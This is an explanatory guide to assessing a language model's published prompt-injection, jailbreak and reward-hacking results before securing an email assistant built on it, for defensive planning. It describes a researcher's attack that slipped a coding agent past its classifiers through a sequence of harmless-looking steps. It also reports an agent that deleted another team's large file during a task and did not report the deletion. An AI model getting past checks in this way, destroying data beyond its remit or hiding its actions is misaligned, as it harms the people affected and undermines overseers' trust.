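# Assessing a specific language model before designing its security

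## What does it mean to start a security design from the model?

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it one token (a small piece of text) at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large amount of writing. Most organisations that build products on language models pay a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access, or download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run, instead of training their own. They then write software around the model. Such a team can start its security design from the model it has picked. Before choosing protections, it finds out how often the model obeys instructions hidden in data, how it fails when nobody is attacking it, and what its developer and outside testers have published about it.

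The team collects a model profile, which is the available knowledge about one version of a model in one configuration, covering its abilities, tendencies, failure modes and resistance to attack. The profile helps the team judge the risk surface, meaning all the ways someone can attack the deployed model or it can cause harm by itself. The profile is worth collecting because models differ widely. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the startup Gray Swan in which hidden instructions compromised the most resistant model 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and the least resistant 94.3%.

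The running example here is an assistant that a company attaches to its public inbox. It reads incoming email, searches the company's files and can send replies. In the simplest version, no employee approves the replies first. This is an ordinary product, and the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man lists assistants with access to email, files and calendars among the uses that hidden instructions put at risk. Anyone who knows the address can send text to the model, the files contain information outsiders should not see, and the replies send text outside the company. Some practitioners call this combination of private data, untrusted content and an outward channel the "lethal trifecta". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, uses nearly the same example in its June 2026 issue brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*.

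### The model, the harness and the deployed system

The model in this assistant only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a mailbox. The harness, which is the code, prompts and tools through which the model runs, does that. When a message arrives, the harness puts it in a prompt with the company's standing instructions (the system prompt) and sends the prompt to the model. If the output contains a request for a file search, the harness runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a finished reply, which the harness sends to the mail server. The deployed system is all of this plus the accounts, permissions, filters and logs around it, and the people who watch them. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, repeats a common comparison of the model to an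 engine, which cannot go anywhere without a chassis.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the same model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the bare API. A test result therefore applies to the configuration tested, and a team that runs the model under a different prompt cannot assume it will get the same result.

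Different parties control different parts of the system, and the Frontier Model Forum divides the work among five of them.

| Party | Its part in securing an agent | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anticipate likely deployments; train and defend the model against prompt injection and similar attacks | The laboratory that trained the model |
| Deployer | Isolate the agent, give it the least access it needs, check inputs and outputs, monitor, keep logs | The company that runs the assistant |
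| Tool and harness providers | Supply components that others build in | The vendor of the file-search connector |
| Third parties the agent deals with | Possibly detect how much authority the agent has | A supplier whose own systems receive the replies |
| Users | Choose the tasks; grant and revoke permissions | Staff who decide which folders to connect |

The brief words most of this as what each party *can* do, so it is better read as describing who is able to act than as assigning liability. Its more important point for design is that models and harnesses fail probabilistically, in ways that are hard to predict, while the execution environment and tool access can be restricted with conventional controls that either permit an action or block it. The same successful attack may achieve little against an agent in a tight sandbox but leak a company's data if the agent has broad file access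 and stored passwords.

### Attacks, rates and defences

A threat model is a team's account of who might attack its system, how, and for what gain. For the email assistant, one entry could be that an outsider writes to the public address to get the contents of the contracts folder. Developers often use the term differently. The threat-modelling part of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical threats, meaning harm that a user might do to the world with the model's help. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses "risk modelling" instead because threat modelling has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. A deployer therefore cannot rely on the developer's threat model to cover attacks on a mailbox.

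Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in data the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. He explains that this works because the application joins its own instructions and the applicant's text into one prompt. In SQL injection, attackers put commands into form fields, and database software solved the problem by keeping commands and data in separate channels. A language model has no such channels because it predicts each token from a single sequence containing both instructions and data. Training can make the model favour the application's instructions, but the underlying mechanism still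 does not distinguish them from data.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse, as when an employee persuades the email assistant to draft a phishing message. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but in indirect injection the user is more often the victim and may never see the injected text.

The attack success rate is the share of either attack attempts or test scenarios in which the attack reached its goal, and it means little unless the reader knows which was counted. For Claude Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes 0.2% when the attacker had one attempt and 2.0% when the attacker had fifteen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of zero for the same model across 129 browser scenarios.

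It helps to name defences by who controls them. A safeguard is a measure the model's developer adds to block misuse or attack, such as training the model to refuse requests for malware. A mitigation is any measure the deploying team takes to lower a risk, such as letting the email assistant write only to approved recipients. Published documents do not follow this usage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, for instance, uses "mitigations" for both "model-level" measures (safety training) and "product-level" ones (sandboxing, restricted network access).

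### Capability, propensity and robustness

A profile has to distinguish what the model can do, what it tends to do unprompted, and how well it resists an attacker. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, and a security measure that helps with one may not help with the others.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes its definition of *capability* from philosophy: a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model that refuses to write malware during a test may therefore still be able to write it. For this reason the EU code describes elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the full range of what a model can do before they measure it.

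The deploying team decides which tasks and tools to give the model based on its capabilities. If the model cannot reliably tell a complaint from an invoice, the team needs to narrow the task or use another model. If the model is very good at operating software, the assistant is more useful, but an attacker who takes control of it also gains more, which is a reason to withhold every tool the task does not need.

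*Propensity* is what a model tends to do without anyone attacking it. The EU code's list includes misalignment with human intent, invented facts, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. Another example is reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task without doing the intended task. The email assistant, for instance, might mark enquiries as resolved without answering them. There is some evidence that propensities are distinct from capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends item response theory, a statistical method used in many school exams that relates the chance of a right answer to the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The paper presents tests for four tendencies, including risk aversion and making claims beyond one's knowledge. Between systems of similar capability, differences in these tendencies produced predictable differences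 in task performance.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, and finds that general capability is largely unrelated to safe behaviour. Its scenarios put the models under pressure, so the result may not carry over to routine work such as handling email. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the most capable model will also behave safely.

Screening incoming mail won't help if a model tends to behave badly on its own, because no hostile message is involved. The useful measures are checking the outcome, requiring a person's approval before any consequential action, or using a model with a better record.

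In security, *robustness* is how well a model's good behaviour holds up when somebody attacks it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats robustness as related to ordinary safety but separate, and gives two reasons why the two scores can diverge. A system that already behaves poorly may lose proportionally less under attack. A developer may also have trained a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless, and that system can score better under attack than without one. A small drop in score under attack is therefore not enough to call a model robust.

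An attacker chooses the input and can try again after a failure, so a model's average behavior on ordinary mail is a poor guide to what a determined stranger can get it to do. The defense has to limit the actions a stranger's text can trigger. Repeated attempts can also help the defender. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so a log of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

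Current documents report these properties under separate headings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) puts jailbreaks and prompt injection under robustness, and obeying restrictions and avoiding deception under alignment. Some of these properties can also improve while others worsen within one release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes gains in coding and computer use over Opus 5, and equal or better results on every prompt injection test it reports. But in the card's agent tests, which ran without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

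### Two places to begin

A team can start its security design from a profile of the model. It shortlists models, reads what others have found about them, tests them in its own application, lists the weaknesses and fits a mitigation to each. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, expected developers to use documentation in much this way, to compare candidate models and inform design decisions. Sidhpurwala and colleagues call the section on known limitations perhaps the most actionable part of a system's documentation, because it lets an organisation choose compensating controls, such as an extra filter or a human check, where the system is weak. This approach is attractive because every restriction reduces usefulness somewhat, and a team that knows where its model fails can concentrate its restrictions there.

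The other way is to start from limits that hold for any model. The team assumes that a stranger's email can make the model output anything, asks what the worst output could do through the connected tools, and removes whatever it cannot accept. It uses model-independent controls, which are limits that ordinary code or permissions enforce whatever the model outputs. David C argues for this order because he regards language models as "inherently confusable", so that a team can reduce the risk of injection but cannot expect to eliminate it. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from some party should hold no more privileges than that party has. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not search the contracts folder, however well the model had scored. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate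 the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

In practice the two approaches overlap, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends using trained resistance and hard limits together. The approaches differ on whether a good test record should ever be a reason to give a model a permission it would not otherwise get.

### From model cards to system cards

A security design can start from a model's profile only if somebody has written one, and for most of the history of machine learning nobody did. Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, published their proposal for such profiles in October 2018 and presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. They were concerned with systematic errors, not attackers. Researchers had found such errors in commercial systems, but only after the systems were in use. For example, the graduate student Joy Buolamwini discovered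 that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face. Trained models came with almost nothing comparable to the datasheets that describe how electronic components perform under different conditions.

The paper's remedy was a "model card" of one to two pages, with nine headings that run from model details and intended use to caveats and recommendations. The card reports performance for each group and for combinations of groups. The paper's two worked examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. None of the nine headings covers resistance to attack. That omission was reasonable for a smile detector, which returns a label and has no files to leak.

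Model cards spread widely, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 of them. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising a broader document, the system card, on the argument that describing the model alone misses risks that arise where data, model and product meet. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards with their major models, while Google still calls its documents model cards. The documents have also grown longer, and a blog post by ypyl, *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), counts 212 pages in that card.

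Despite its name, a developer's system card cannot describe the system that a deployer will build. Longer cards are not necessarily more current, either. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that documentation is scattered across model cards, system cards, white papers and blog posts, and that major changes to a model rarely prompt an update. At least one developer shows signs of improving on updates, as OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 lists a change log first in its contents.

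## What is published about a specific model, and how should it be read?

A company choosing a model for its email assistant wants to know how often each candidate would follow instructions in a stranger's message. For a model from a large developer, it can usually find a system card, documentation for programmers, a launch announcement and a few outside tests. Everything except the outside tests comes from the developer or from testers the developer chose. The developer's material is still the most detailed evidence that exists for most models, and a team can learn a good deal from it by checking what each number measures.

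### What a team can find

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, most of which have little to do with an email assistant. It has long chapters on weapons, the model's own welfare, and its scores in mathematics and programming. Prompt injection takes up seven pages. A few other passages also belong in the assistant's profile because they describe faults that could produce a bad reply to a customer without any attacker. Opus 5 sometimes gives a confident answer when it is unsure. Compared with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, it is more accurate overall but makes slightly more false factual claims, and it ignores explicit constraints about as often.

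Anthropic also shows, perhaps unintentionally, why a topic's absence from a card proves little about the model. It had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a near-final draft of the alignment chapter with the company's internal records. Anthropic's instructions ruled out competitively sensitive information, details that would draw attention to ways of misusing the model, and claims the company could not yet support. The review still found that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, and Anthropic revised the chapter in response. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the exchange, but a reader of any card should assume that similar gaps remain.

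Documentation for programmers is worth a security team's time, even though it looks like writing advice. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists ways that model behaves differently from Opus 5, along with changes to prompts and harnesses that address them. Its topics include unattended tasks, refusals that the safeguards trigger, and pasted text in user messages. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*, reports that Anthropic asks developers to retest their effort settings, which control how much work the model puts into a task. A team that upgrades without retesting them is running an untested configuration.

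Launch announcements are the least careful of these documents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's system card of the same date makes the weaker claim that the model's results were equal or better on every test, and that is the wording to copy into a risk assessment.

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires the company that puts a general-purpose model on the market (the "provider") to draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, help them meet their own duties under the Act, and contain at least the items in Annex XII.

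Those items are mostly descriptive. Annex XII lists the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, distribution methods, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It also lists the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integrating the model, and information about the training data. It does not list attack success rates. Annex XI mentions evaluation results and adversarial testing for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, but it governs a file that the provider keeps for regulators.

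A company could reasonably argue that "limitations" include a weakness to hidden instructions, and ask for figures on it. However, the Act protects trade secrets and exempts many models released under free and open-source licences unless they pose systemic risk. Providers must also make documentation available to companies that build on their models, but they need not publish it, so a team may have to ask. For Claude models in the European Economic Area, it would ask Anthropic Ireland, Limited, which Anthropic names as the provider there.

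### One card, many rates

The injection pages of the Opus 5 card cover four tests. One uses the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several model developers. Its attacks come from a competition in which participants tried to make leading models do things such as leak private data, destroy files or make an unintended payment, across 28 scenarios. The benchmark includes 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Schneier on Security quotes the benchmark's figures for Opus 5, which are 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at fifteen.

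The other three tests use attackers that refine their attacks, and each covers one *surface*, Anthropic's word for the kind of environment in which the model works. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan. "Computer use" means operating a desktop through its graphical interface. In the browser test, the attacks come from professional red-teamers, whose job is to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. Anthropic ran each test with and without additional safeguards, and with *thinking* (written reasoning before the model acts) on and off.

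| Surface | Thinking | No added safeguards: attempts | No added safeguards: scenarios | Added safeguards: attempts | Added safeguards: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (200 attempts per scenario) | On | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| | Off | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use (200 attempts per scenario) | On | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| | Off | 0.39% | 1 of 14 | 0.43% | 1 of 14 |
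| Browser (10 attempts per scenario) | On | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| | Off | 4.30% | 15 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

A reader could accurately cite 0%, 0.56% or 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) from these results as the attack success rate for Opus 5.

The share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds depends on how widely the successes are spread. In coding with thinking on, 0.56% of 8,000 attempts succeeded, or about 45, and these fell in 13 different scenarios. In computer use with thinking on, the rate was almost the same, at 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, but all of the roughly 15 successes fell in one scenario. The 0.54% is therefore an average of about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other thirteen.

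Attack success rates vary by surface. The browser rate for Opus 5 is several times its coding rate, and the differences are far larger for other models. Without added safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 with thinking on succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in the browser. An earlier VentureBeat article reports the same pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted every attack in a coding test, even with 200 attempts per scenario. In computer use with thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios.

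Anthropic's results for coding, computer use and browsers come from different attackers. Gray Swan tuned the coding attacker on earlier models, and Anthropic then ran it on Opus 5. The computer-use attacker trained directly on the test cases, and the browser attacks came from people. Part of the difference in results is therefore due to the attackers, and the card doesn't give enough information to separate their effect from that of the surface. The results don't establish that browsers are simply more dangerous than code editors.

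According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 roughly matched Anthropic's larger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, even though computer use had looked strong in the other test.

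**Thinking.** Reasoning before acting can make a model more or less vulnerable to attack. In Anthropic's May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, thinking cut the rate of successful attempts from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. For Opus 5, thinking slightly raised the rate in coding and slightly lowered it in the browser. A team therefore cannot assume that a rule such as "leave thinking on for security" will hold on another surface or for the model's successor.

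Many published figures do not state the setting. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) covers a study in which Cisco researchers tried to jailbreak models over several turns of conversation. They succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, the default, and about half as often with reasoning on. They found no sign of this kind of variation in any public benchmark or model card they reviewed. Anthropic's injection results are an exception, at least for the attacks they cover.

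**Safeguards.** For Opus 4.8 in the browser with thinking on, the May card reports that attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The July card repeats the 31.5%, on the same 129 environments, but gives 0.08% with safeguards. Anthropic had tested the same model with different safeguards: in May, the protections it then deployed in its products, and in July, *auto mode*, its strongest set. Auto mode combines probes, which inspect incoming content for hidden instructions, with a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking actions. The zero that The Decoder reported for Opus 5 in the browser also depends on auto mode. In the coding and computer-use tests, "with safeguards" means the probes alone.

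Even one model in one product can have two different attack success rates with safeguards. On its page about prompt injection defences, Anthropic reports that its own adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The older safeguards barely helped, which a reader would not guess from a rate labelled only "with safeguards".

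The email assistant will probably get none of these protections. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's own browser products and that API customers get the model without that protection. It advises buyers to confirm in writing which number will apply to their integration. The company should therefore use the results measured without added safeguards, from the test closest to its assistant's work. The assistant calls tools to search files and send mail. Of the four tests, only the IPI benchmark covers such work, mixed with coding and computer use, so the company should start with 0.2% and 2.0%. If the assistant also opens links in a browser, the 3.70% applies to that part of its work.

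Those figures could overstate or understate the real risk. Anthropic considers its adaptive tests harsher than reality, because a real attacker usually cannot practise on the target and risks detection with every attempt. But an attacker who learned on older models may miss weaknesses specific to a new one, and Anthropic acknowledges this limitation in its Opus 4.8 browser test. Anthropic also ran a week-long bounty for Opus 4.8, paying outside experts for successful attacks on the live model. It was still preparing the Opus 5 bounty when the card appeared, so the July edition has no results from people attacking that model directly for a reward.

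### What repeated attempts do to a rate

Anyone can write to a public inbox as often as they like, so the company needs to know how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts.

Suppose a test has several scenarios, and each attack attempt on scenario *i* succeeds with probability pᵢ. If one attempt does not affect the next, *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The expected share of scenarios broken within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all the scenarios.

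It is tempting to take the published rate for one attempt, which is the average *p* of all the pᵢ, and calculate 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ directly. That is right only if every scenario is equally hard. Otherwise the result is too high, because further attempts on a scenario that has already broken add nothing to the count. (In mathematical terms the function is concave in *p* for any *k* above 1, so its average cannot exceed its value at the average. This is Jensen's inequality.)

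In an extreme case, two models could both have a 1% attack success rate for single attempts, but model A has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt in every scenario, while model B always fails in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the rest. After 100 attempts per scenario, an attacker can expect to have succeeded at least once in about 63% of the scenarios against A, but still only 1% against B.

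Real series lie between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives three figures for Opus 4.5 from one Gray Swan test. Anthropic lists this test in the model's card as the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. The other series below come from the IPI results in the Opus 5 card.

| Model and benchmark | 1 attempt | More attempts, as published | If all scenarios were equal |
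|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| | | 63.0% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), IPI | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 37.6% |

Every published figure falls below the equal-scenario calculation, as the inequality implies. Rounding does not explain the gap for Opus 5, because a true single-attempt rate from 0.15% to 0.25% would give between 2.2% and 3.7% with equal scenarios.

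The gap is evidence of how the weaknesses are distributed. Suppose that attacks on Opus 4.5 never succeed in 37% of the scenarios and succeed 7.5% of the time on each attempt in the other 63%. The formula then gives 4.7% for one attempt, about 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, which almost exactly matches the published series. Other distributions would fit too, so the scenarios may not divide this neatly. The example still shows why a single point is not enough to extend the curve. Extrapolating from the 4.7% alone would predict that attacks succeed in nearly every scenario within a hundred attempts, but they failed in more than a third.

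The company is running only one scenario, its email assistant, and does not know that scenario's pᵢ. The published average is consistent with three very different possibilities. If pᵢ were 0.2%, an attacker would need about 346 emails for an even chance of success. If it were about 7.5%, as in the one weak scenario in the computer-use test, nine emails would be enough. If the assistant resembled the other thirteen scenarios, it might withstand any number of emails.

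The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but the assistant answers its mail, so a good attacker can use the replies to improve the next message. Each attempt is then more likely to succeed than the last, and the curve can rise faster than the formula predicts.

The two benchmarks also don't show that Anthropic's models went from 63% to 2%, because the attacks, scenarios and numbers of attempts all differ. Anthropic says in the Opus 4.8 card that it used to report direct injections, in which the user is the attacker, from the ART benchmark but later dropped them, so anyone comparing older ART figures with newer ones has to check which kinds of injection each includes. Anthropic has since retired ART because its models were resisting nearly everything in it.

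### Four developers, four kinds of disclosure

Comparing different companies' disclosures is even harder than comparing Anthropic's cards with one another. VentureBeat compared the mid-2026 disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that no two matched. There is no industry standard for measuring prompt injection, so each company had chosen its own test, unit and level of detail. Later sources add information about OpenAI (Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, 2026), Google's newer models (iAfrica) and Meta's Muse Spark (Anthropic's Opus 5 card).

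| Developer | Disclosure in VentureBeat's comparison | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8: attack success on four surfaces, with and without safeguards for three of them, plus a live bounty | Opus 5: the results above |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks through connectors (links to outside services) | GPT-5.6 Sol: over 97% accuracy on several indirect injection benchmarks; 0.05% failures against OpenAI's own automated attacker |
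| Google | Gemini 3: a claim of stronger resistance, without a number | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon: 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, in Gray Swan's outside test |
| Meta | Llama: attack success cut from 17.6% to 1.75% by separate guardrail software, on the public AgentDojo benchmark | Muse Spark: 16.5% within 15 attempts on the IPI benchmark, published by Anthropic |

OpenAI's 0.963 is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 31.5%, because it comes from attacks that OpenAI already knew, on one surface, and a higher score is better. The previous model, GPT-5.4-thinking, had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or more than eighteenfold. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI did not present the change as a regression. A small drop in a high robustness score is easy to overlook, so it helps to subtract such scores from one before comparing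 them.

OpenAI's later disclosure is fuller but should be read with the same care. GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, learns by playing against defending models and earns a reward whenever it makes one fail. In a copy of a public injection contest, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, where human red-teamers had succeeded in only a small share. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train every release since GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

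Successful training should produce a figure that low, but the figure is weaker evidence about attackers whose methods were absent from the training. On the IPI benchmark, a single attempt succeeded against the same model 3.1% of the time, around sixty times as often. One test uses direct injection and the other indirect, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker. It is still a good reason to ask whether a developer trained the model against the attacker that produced the score. The 3.1% also calls for some caution, because Anthropic published it about a competitor's model. Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public endpoints, with whatever safeguards those included.

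Google's and Meta's mid-2026 disclosures have larger gaps. VentureBeat found that Google discussed injection among Gemini 3's mitigations and red-teamed the model in other areas, but published no injection rate for it. Meta's figures measure LlamaFirewall, software that sits around a model, so the 1.75% does not apply to a Llama model run without it. The table's figures for Muse Spark and the Gemini 4 models come from outside the companies that made the models, so they are more independent, but they don't cover surfaces or settings.

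Anthropic discloses the most of the four on this subject. thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, makes a broader complaint, calling OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after the much longer cards for two of Anthropic's. VentureBeat treats the 31.5%, the worst-looking number in its comparison, as the only solid evidence there. That seems right about the quality of the evidence, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's models are safer, since a long card can describe a weak model. Still, a buyer who marks down the company with the worst published rate, and gives the benefit of the doubt to a company with no rate, rewards companies for not publishing. Buyers would do better to follow VentureBeat's rule and treat a surface their product uses as untested if the developer has published nothing for it.

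### A score of zero and a targeted attack

Even a detailed result from an outside tester may not predict what a determined attacker will achieve. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In auto mode, it runs commands without asking for permission and relies on automatic checks to block dangerous ones. Anthropic commissioned an outside evaluation of Opus 5 in this mode. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the evaluators ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported a prompt injection success rate of 0.00%.

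On August 26, 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on the same model in the same mode. In the attack, a user asks Claude Code to summarise a web page, and the agent ends up running the attacker's code. Rehberger tried three variants five times each and succeeded three, three and four times, which is why reports of his work give a success rate of "60 to 80%". He called the figure "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Fifteen runs are very few, and the rate describes a finished attack, without counting any designs that failed during development.

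The two results, 0 successes in 720 runs and 10 in 15, concern different attacks, and the difference between them is too large to be explained by chance. If Rehberger's attack had been a 73rd scenario in the commissioned test and had succeeded two times in three, the average success rate across all 73 would still have been only about 0.9%. The average can therefore be very low even when one attack works most of the time, and an attacker can use that attack repeatedly.

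In The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger explains that the checks did not stop him because each step the agent took looked harmless, and the damage came from the sequence. A classifier that looks for dangerous actions would detect little in such a sequence. Rehberger had also planned around one of the model's safety refusals.

This also weakens an argument in the Opus 5 card. Anthropic reasons that an attack must defeat auto mode's two layers independently, because one acts on incoming content and the other on outgoing actions. But the layers are independent only if they fail for different reasons, and an attack made entirely of innocent-looking parts may pass both for the same reason.

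Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not as a security guarantee. Anthropic did not respond to The Register's request for comment, and The Next Web found no public statement from the company about the finding.

That is a more modest account than Anthropic had given before. Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, had asked Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar how they run Claude Code safely within Anthropic. They said almost everyone there uses auto mode, and Wu added that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". She was comparing auto mode with a human reviewer who approves each action. Anthropic later published a test of such reviewers, in which the testing company replaced one permission prompt partway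 through a session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and recorded whether each of 1,053 paid testers approved it. Auto mode could well catch such commands more reliably than an inattentive person and still fail against Rehberger. He advises distrusting the model's output and running coding agents in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what they can access and the network settings limit where they can send data.

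## How much do models differ, and does their order hold across tests?

Developers test their own models in different ways, and VentureBeat found in mid-2026 that buyers could not compare the resulting figures. That year, several outside organisations published comparisons that each put many models through the same test, and they found very wide gaps between models. The order of the models often changes with the property tested, although some of the reported reversals look weaker on inspection.

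### Hidden instructions and cheating

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the largest of these comparisons, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. The company writes the benchmarks, runs new releases on them, and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

The tracker's test for indirect prompt injection measures the chance that an agent is compromised within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, and iAfrica puts Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti.bg reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last, at 94.3%. If every attack on a given model were equally likely to work, a single attack would succeed about 17% of the time against Nemotron and 0.16% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon. That gap would be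 more than a hundredfold, which the 15-attack figures understate because they cannot exceed 100%.

The tracker measures reward hacking separately, with no attacker involved. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

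OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Three more OpenAI models came next, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in only one scenario would score 0.8% if it did so in a fifth of its runs there, and 4% if it did so in all of them. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 could therefore come from a single scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to average 62.8%.

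Fakti.bg takes the tracker's results as a sign that a model's performance depends heavily on the type of test, but the published best and worst scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Google has the best score on injection and the worst on reward hacking, but for two different models, and a third, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. The results do show that a developer's name is a poor substitute for a model's own results. Whether a model is open or closed isn't a reliable guide either. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to injection, and several had some of the highest reward-hacking rates, but the two highest rates belong to closed models.

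Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has ties to companies whose models it ranks. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a paper on Gray Swan's public injection competition. Nvidia came last on injection and Google, which had no employees among the paper's co-authors, came first, which is some evidence against favouritism. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for reward hacking, so a second tester's results would be welcome there.

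### Jailbreaks by users

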